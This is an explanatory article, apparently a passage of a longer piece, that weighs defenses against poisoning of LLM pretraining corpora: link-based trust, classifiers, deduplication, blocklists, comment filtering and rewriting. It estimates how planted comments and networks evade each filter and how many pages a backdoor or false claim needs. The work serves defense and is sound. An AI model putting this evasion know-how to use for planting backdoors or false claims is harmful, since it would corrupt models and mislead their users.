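t(p) = α × (sum over sites q linking to p of t(q) / number of sites q links to) + (1 − α) × d(p)

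Here t(p) is the trust score of site p. The checked sites, called seeds, share a starting score of 1 equally, so d(p) is 1 divided by the number of seeds if p is a seed and 0 otherwise. The factor α, usually 0.85, weakens trust with every link. A site divides its trust among the sites it links to, because people tend to choose links less carefully when they add hundreds.

In an invented example, a veterinary association is the only seed. It links to a garden magazine and a gardening forum. The forum links to a rose growers' club and also to Fernway, because Fernway's maker posted its address in a comment. Nobody has linked to a new hobby blog yet.

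| Site | Source of trust | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Veterinary association | seed | 0.15 × 1 = 0.150 |
| Garden magazine | half of the association's trust | 0.85 × 0.150 / 2 = 0.064 |
| Gardening forum | half of the association's trust | 0.85 × 0.150 / 2 = 0.064 |
| Fernway | half of the forum's trust | 0.85 × 0.064 / 2 = 0.027 |
| Hobby blog | none | 0 |

Fernway gets more trust than the honest blog. Gyöngyi and colleagues saw both errors in their seven-page example, where a bad page with one link from a good page scored 0.13 and a good page with no incoming links scored 0. They name unmoderated message boards as one place where spammers get links from good pages.

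"Combating Web Spam with TrustRank" tested its method on 31 million sites from the AltaVista search engine. One researcher examined 1,250 candidate seeds by hand and accepted only 178, each controlled by an identifiable institution or company. The researchers then sorted all the sites into 20 groups by trust, did the same by PageRank, and labeled a sample. The five most trusted groups contained almost no spam, while almost 20 percent of the second-highest PageRank group was spam.

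A search engine benefits from this because users mostly see the top of the list. The same scores would have worked much less well as a corpus filter. Keeping only the ten most trusted groups would have raised the share of good sites in the sample from 82 to 86 percent. We calculate from the published rates that it would have removed about 59 percent of the spam sites and 45 percent of the good ones.

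More than 13 million of the 31 million sites had no incoming links, so no trust could reach them. Gyöngyi and colleagues consider it "not critical" to separate good sites from bad in this group, since they rank low anyway. A model developer can't ignore these sites so easily, because the model trains on their pages too.

Adding seeds has limited benefit. In *Topical TrustRank*, Wu, Goel and Davison started from 194,000 pages in a web directory, but about 80 percent of the 65 million pages in their crawl still received no trust. Long seed lists are also hard to check. A second list, of 20,005 Swiss sites, included 95 that a search company had labeled as spam.

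Wu and colleagues also found that TrustRank favors subjects with many seeds. When they calculated trust separately for each subject and added up the scores, the number of known spam sites in the top ten of 20 groups fell from 58 to 42, and further refinements reduced it to 33. A developer could do the same for languages, so that English seeds don't dominate. But the change also raises the rank of spam in small communities, which is a drawback when a seeder writes about something few others have covered.

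### Trust as crawl priority or sampling weight

A crawler could use TrustRank in place of harmonic centrality, visiting trusted sites first and taking more pages from them. After the crawl, a developer could use it as a sampling weight. A simple rule would keep each page with probability t / 0.05, or always if t is above 0.05. In the example, this rule keeps every page from the magazine and the forum, about 54 percent of Fernway's pages, and none of the blog's.

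The rule doesn't help if Fernway's maker puts the claim itself in a forum comment. The page with the comment inherits the forum's score, so the rule always keeps it. Gyöngyi and colleagues had a similar problem when labeling their sample. They set aside 22 sites that hosted personal pages because each had too many contributors to be labeled good or bad as a whole.

Experiments with other link scores suggest that such a policy could make a crawl less diverse. Ostendorff (2026), in *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data*, simulated crawls with room for only 10 percent of the available pages. Visiting sites in order of harmonic centrality, one such score, collected between 0.7 and 1.8 times as many high-quality pages as visiting them in random order, depending on which classifier judged quality. It also roughly halved the number of top-level domains, the endings such as .com and .ch.

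A sampling policy worked better. The simulated crawler fetched three pages from every site, then went deeper into the sites whose samples scored best. With a small budget, it collected up to 7.8 times as many high-quality pages per fetch as a crawler that took the same small number of pages from every site. Under this policy, a poorly connected site can still be crawled deeply if its sample scores well. But Ostendorff uses "quality" to mean a classifier's prediction of how useful a page will be in training, so a site full of well-written planted articles could also score well.

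In *Hubs or Fringes*, Badoni, Chen and Wang (2026) tested using link scores to select documents after the crawl. They gave every page the score of its host and trained models with 1.4 billion parameters on different selections. Models trained on random pages averaged 39.8 percent on 23 tests, and models trained on pages from the hosts that scored highest on a measure similar to PageRank averaged 39.6 percent. Models trained on an equal mix of pages from the best-connected and most isolated hosts, by another measure, averaged 41.4 percent. Training only on pages from isolated hosts improved factual knowledge by about one point. A developer who keeps only well-connected sites may therefore lose useful knowledge along with planted text. Reducing the weight of unfamiliar sites would lose less of that knowledge than excluding them, but it would also stop fewer planted documents.

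Newer methods combine links with other signals. *CrediBench* (Kondrup, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses links, page text and changes over time, all from Common Crawl, to predict whether a domain is credible. Its classifier was right 85 percent of the time, compared with 56 percent for the baseline. But nearly all of the 662,575 labeled domains came from phishing collections, and only 4,818 from misinformation lists, so the accuracy figure mostly measures how well the model recognizes phishing. In a separate test on news sites that experts had rated from 0 to 1, the average error fell from 0.162 to 0.107. Predicting these ratings is closer to what a developer needs, but the method still gives each domain a single score.

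### Classifiers that score whole documents

A quality filter evaluates a page's text but usually gives the whole page a single score, and a planted comment of 37 words makes up less than 4 percent of a 1,000-word page. This may be why, in the test by Graf and colleagues, pages with planted comments passed the filters about as often as pages with natural ones (5.5 against 7.2 percent). Even if that difference was real, a seeder could make up for it with about 30 percent more attempts.

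Documents that are faulty throughout can also pass. Zhang and colleagues ran Poison Fountain's error-filled text through the classifier used for the DCLM corpus. The classifier scored 42.6 percent of the samples above its cutoff, compared with 11.2 percent of ordinary English pages, though other steps in the DCLM pipeline removed nearly all of the faulty text. The code filter barely lowered the share of audited code samples that were defective, from 66.5 percent to 65.2 percent.

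They also tested examples from three published attacks known to change models. For each attack, they compared how often the planted documents and the clean originals survived. The survival rates never differed by more than 6.4 percentage points, and in some tests the planted versions survived more often.

Developers built these classifiers to find text that resembles good training data. Web spam was easier to detect because spammers had to influence a ranking formula, which they did with repeated keywords and dense links. A corpus seeder only needs the text to be included, so they can write ordinary prose.

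One improvement would be to score each passage separately, so that a good article no longer makes up for a bad comment. This would catch gibberish, but a fluent sentence saying that slug bait is safe for dogs looks much like one saying that it isn't, so telling them apart requires checking the claim.

Language models could do some of that checking, although Zhang and colleagues got poor results. They gave six models and three human annotators the same instructions for finding defects in Poison Fountain's output. On a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement, the models scored between 0.16 and 0.57 against the human labels, while the humans scored 0.92 among themselves. Better models might agree with humans more closely, but a developer would still have to check billions of documents, and many claims on the web have no agreed answer to check them against.

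A stricter classifier also removes more good text. Becchetti and colleagues adjusted a spam classifier to weigh missed spam more heavily than false alarms. Its detection rate rose from 65.8 to 84.1 percent, but the share of normal hosts it flagged tripled, from 2.8 to 8.6 percent. In a corpus the size of Olmo 3's, with 3.15 billion web documents, 8.6 percent is about 270 million documents.

### Copies and near-copies

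Removing duplicates works well against a seeder who publishes the same text many times. Software can find exact copies by comparing short digital fingerprints. For near-copies, it often uses a method called MinHash, which estimates how many short runs of words two pages have in common:

similarity = runs that appear in both pages / runs that appear in either page

Suppose a filter compares 1,000-word pages by their five-word runs and removes one of any two pages that share at least 80 percent of them. If one page is a copy of another with a single 20-word passage changed, the two share 972 of 1,020 runs, or 95 percent, and the filter removes one. But if two unrelated pages share only a planted 37-word comment, they have 33 of 1,959 runs in common, or less than 2 percent, and both stay.

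Duplicate removal made no difference when Graf and colleagues added it to their filters, because it compared whole documents and each comment sat on a different page. The Olmo 3 pipeline also deletes long passages that recur across documents. This might remove a long comment pasted into thousands of pages, but a 37-word comment may be too short.

Zhang and colleagues compared reused and freshly generated text in Common Crawl. One blogger's homemade tarpit served a small set of pages under many addresses, including one page under 13. Common Crawl's 179 captures of this tarpit contained only 55 distinct documents. Poison Fountain and Nepenthes generate new text for each request or each address, and their 525 captures contained 509 distinct documents. Removing duplicates would therefore eliminate about 69 percent of the captures from the homemade tarpit and 3 percent of those from Poison Fountain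 and Nepenthes.

This defense can catch the Pravda network's copied articles but not its translations, since a French version shares almost no runs of words with an English one. A language model can also reword an article for far less than a writer would charge.

Duplicate removal loses little good text because it normally keeps one copy. The main losses are repeated passages that belong in their context, such as a statute quoted in several legal guides.

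### Blocklists and linked networks

Many planted documents can be easier to find than a few if the defender can connect them. Suppose a defender has a 1 percent chance of noticing each page in a campaign. If each finding removes only that page, 990 of 1,000 pages survive on average. If one finding leads the defender to remove the whole network, the campaign survives only if nobody notices any page at all:

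P(network survives) = (1 − d)^N

With d = 0.01, this gives 8 percent for a network of 250 pages and 0.004 percent for one of 1,000. Publishing more pages now makes failure more likely. The formula assumes that the defender has an independent chance of noticing each page and can recognize the rest of the network after finding one.

Research on web spam suggests that such connections are common. Becchetti and colleagues examined links between hosts that volunteers had labeled as spam or normal. For more than 85 percent of spam hosts, over 70 percent of the labeled hosts linking to them were also spam. For more than 75 percent of normal hosts, less than 20 percent of the labeled hosts linking to them were spam.

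They used this pattern by letting the predictions for a host's neighbors influence the prediction for that host. The detection rate rose from 78.7 to 88.4 percent, while the false alarm rate rose only from 5.7 to 6.3 percent. A spammer would have to create about 8.6 hosts for each one that escaped detection, up from 4.7. But the spammers had linked their hosts to raise their ranking. A seeder who doesn't need a ranking has less reason to create those links, so this method may find fewer corpus-seeding networks. The seeder still has some reason to seek links, because Common Crawl uses harmonic centrality to favor well-connected sites.

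Investigators found the Pravda network through other connections, including shared templates and automated copying. Blocking the 88 websites in CheckFirst's dataset would exclude more than 15 million known articles. DFRLab recommends that developers audit archives such as Common Crawl and filter out harmful material before training. TildeOpen's developers already exclude the network.

Developers can also blocklist a network before crawlers capture most of its pages. VIGINUM exposed the network in 2024, when Common Crawl had captured hardly any of its English pages. A developer could have kept later pages out of any new corpus by updating the blocklist as the network added domains. The same list can filter old crawls, but it can't repair a model already trained on the network's pages.

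Public reports leave gaps, however. Zhang and colleagues suggest using online communities' own posts as a warning, but a blocklist based only on the posts they collected would have missed the two sites run by Iocaine's developer, which supplied 88.5 percent of the tool output they found in Common Crawl.

Blocking a domain doesn't block its claims, which may also appear on the sites that link to Pravda articles and in the sources that the network copies. Planted comments are even harder to block, because blocking every site that carries one would also remove the site owners' articles. Removing a single comment doesn't expose the others unless they share an account, an address or similar wording.

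Another approach identifies planted documents by a shared pattern rather than a shared owner. *TraceGuard* (2026) describes a filter for collections of captioned images, based on the idea that planted examples must push a model in a common direction to have much effect. The filter suppressed a range of attacks across 19 test configurations and adjusted how much it removed without knowing how many examples were planted. It also removed good examples from clean collections, and attackers who adapt to it remain a problem. The tests don't show whether it could find 250 planted text documents among billions.

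Blocklists are precise when one operator controls everything on a site, as with the Pravda network. They block much more legitimate content on blogging platforms, where thousands of unrelated people publish under one domain. They also go out of date as domains change hands. Spammers buy expired domains that used to belong to legitimate sites, and an honest owner can take over a blocked domain.

### Separating comments from articles

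Graf and colleagues propose several defenses for comments but didn't test them. The most direct is for the text extractor to recognize comments and either remove them or filter them separately. Only 3.4 percent of the pages they scanned had comment software, so most of the web would be unaffected.

The benefit of removing comments depends on how many comment sections the extractor recognizes. If it misses a tenth of them, a seeder who needed 6,300 open pages to get 250 documents into the corpus would now need about 63,000, which is still a small part of the open pages in a large crawl. Removing comments does the most harm on forums and question-and-answer sites, where they are the main text. Owners of an obscure car or people with a rare illness may have described their experiences nowhere else.

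A milder version would give less weight to pages where anyone can post without an account. If the share of open forms that Graf and colleagues found holds for the main sample, this would affect about 0.8 percent of crawled pages. Like demotion, it would mainly hinder seeders who need a large share of the material on a topic.

Website owners can act earlier by requiring accounts, limiting how fast visitors can post or checking comments before they appear. Changes to WordPress alone could have a large effect, since WordPress pages had about 79 percent of the open forms the researchers counted. These measures don't remove any text from the corpus, but they discourage some honest commenters. They also make work for website owners, though most of the benefit goes to AI developers.

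### Comparing crawls and limiting sources

A developer can also compare a page with its version in an earlier crawl. If an article from 2019 hasn't changed but has gained three comments since last month, the developer can check just the comments or wait for another crawl before using them. Waiting gives the site's moderators time to delete spam.

Comparing a page with an earlier version works only if the archive has one. About a third of the addresses in Common Crawl's August 2026 release were new to the archive. Treating every new page as suspicious would exclude new websites and recent news, but accepting them all would leave many pages unchecked. Honest additions to older pages also show up as new text, so a developer can use the comparison to decide which text to inspect, but not to determine whether that text is good or bad.

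A limit on documents per source works better when the developer can recognize which sites belong to the same network. With a limit of 1,000, counting all 88 Pravda sites as one source would cut their combined allowance from 88,000 documents to 1,000. That would greatly reduce their share of the documents on a contested topic, but 1,000 documents would still be enough for a simple backdoor.

A strict limit on pages per host would lose a lot of good text. Ostendorff estimates that Common Crawl already misses tens of millions of high-quality pages in each crawl he examined, most of them on a small share of hosts. The limit would exclude even more of these. Exempting large reference sites and archives would save their text, but seeders can post on some of those sites too.

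### Rewriting the corpus

Some developers use a language model to rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training on them. Graf and colleagues tested whether this removes planted text. They took pages that had passed all the quality filters, added four kinds of planted text and split each page into paragraphs of up to 225 words. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, then paraphrased each paragraph in the style of Wikipedia.

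| Planted text | Pages tested | Survived rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| A trigger followed by random characters | 257 | 1.2% |
| A trigger followed by a repeated instruction | 310 | 1.0% |
| A trigger attached to a harmful answer | 300 | 6.7% for the trigger, 70.0% for the answer |
| A claim that one company is better than another | 300 | 65.3% |

Rewriting removed most meaningless strings and kept most meaningful statements, as one would expect, since a paraphrase is meant to preserve meaning.

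If only 1.2 percent of the planted strings for a simple backdoor survive rewriting, a seeder needs about 525,000 open pages instead of 6,300. A well-funded campaign might still attempt that, and the result could be different for a trigger made of ordinary words. To plant a claim about a company, a seeder would need only about 1.5 times as many pages as without rewriting. Rewriting might even help the claim by turning a clumsy comment into encyclopedic prose, though the test didn't measure the effect on models trained on the rewritten text.

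The protection also depends on discarding the original pages. If a developer adds rewritten pages to the corpus but keeps the originals, the random strings remain. Discarding the originals means losing dialect, humor, poetry and the wording of historical documents. The rewriting model may also introduce errors, and the developer has to generate roughly as much text as the corpus contains.

### Small languages and new sites

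Graf and colleagues warn that seeders may find it easier to saturate the available text in languages that have little of it, and DFRLab expects propaganda to affect models' answers more clearly in languages other than English. If a smaller language has 900 pages about slug bait instead of 90,000, supplying a tenth of the text takes 100 planted pages instead of 10,000.

Developers who work with small languages therefore need these defenses more, but the loss of good pages also hurts them more. They have fewer trusted sites to use as seeds, and each good page they discard is a larger share of what exists. Classifiers trained on English can also disagree about which language scores higher. In Ostendorff's tests, one scored the typical non-English host at 0.29 and the typical English host at 0.0005, while another scored them at 0.37 and 0.49. If developers use the same cutoff for every language,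 the choice of classifier could determine which language loses most of its text.

New websites have no incoming links, no earlier version in the archive and no record of good behavior. A developer could sample a few of their pages, as in Ostendorff's simulations, and raise the sites' weight in training if later crawls reveal no problems. Honest sites would take longer to reach full weight, and seeders willing to wait would still get their pages included.

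The ratings below are rough, because researchers tested some of these defenses separately and haven't tested others at all. Goals that need a lot of text include changing the answer to a contested question and changing a model's general behavior.

| Defense | Backdoor needing a few hundred documents | Claim about an obscure subject | Goals that need a lot of text | Good text most at risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
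| Link-based trust | Weak if comments on trusted sites are open | Moderate against the seeder's own site | Moderate | New, isolated and small-language sites |
| Document classifiers | Weak | Weak | Weak against fluent text | Unusual styles and languages the classifier judges badly |
| Duplicate removal | Weak if texts vary | Weak if texts vary | Strong against copying, weak against varied text | Passages that many good pages repeat |
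| Blocklists and network detection | Strong against linked sites, weak against scattered comments | Strong once someone identifies the site | Strong against linked sites | Honest pages on shared domains |
| Removing or filtering comments | Strong against comments, none against other pages | Strong against comments, none against other pages | Strong against comments, none against other pages | Forums and firsthand accounts |
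| Comparing crawls | Moderate against new comments | Moderate against new comments | Moderate against new comments | Recent text and new sites |
| Limits per source | Weak | Weak | Strong if the developer recognizes the network | Large archives and reference sites |
| Rewriting without keeping originals | Strong against meaningless strings | Weak | Weak against plain claims, untested for general behavior | Original wording, dialect and small languages |
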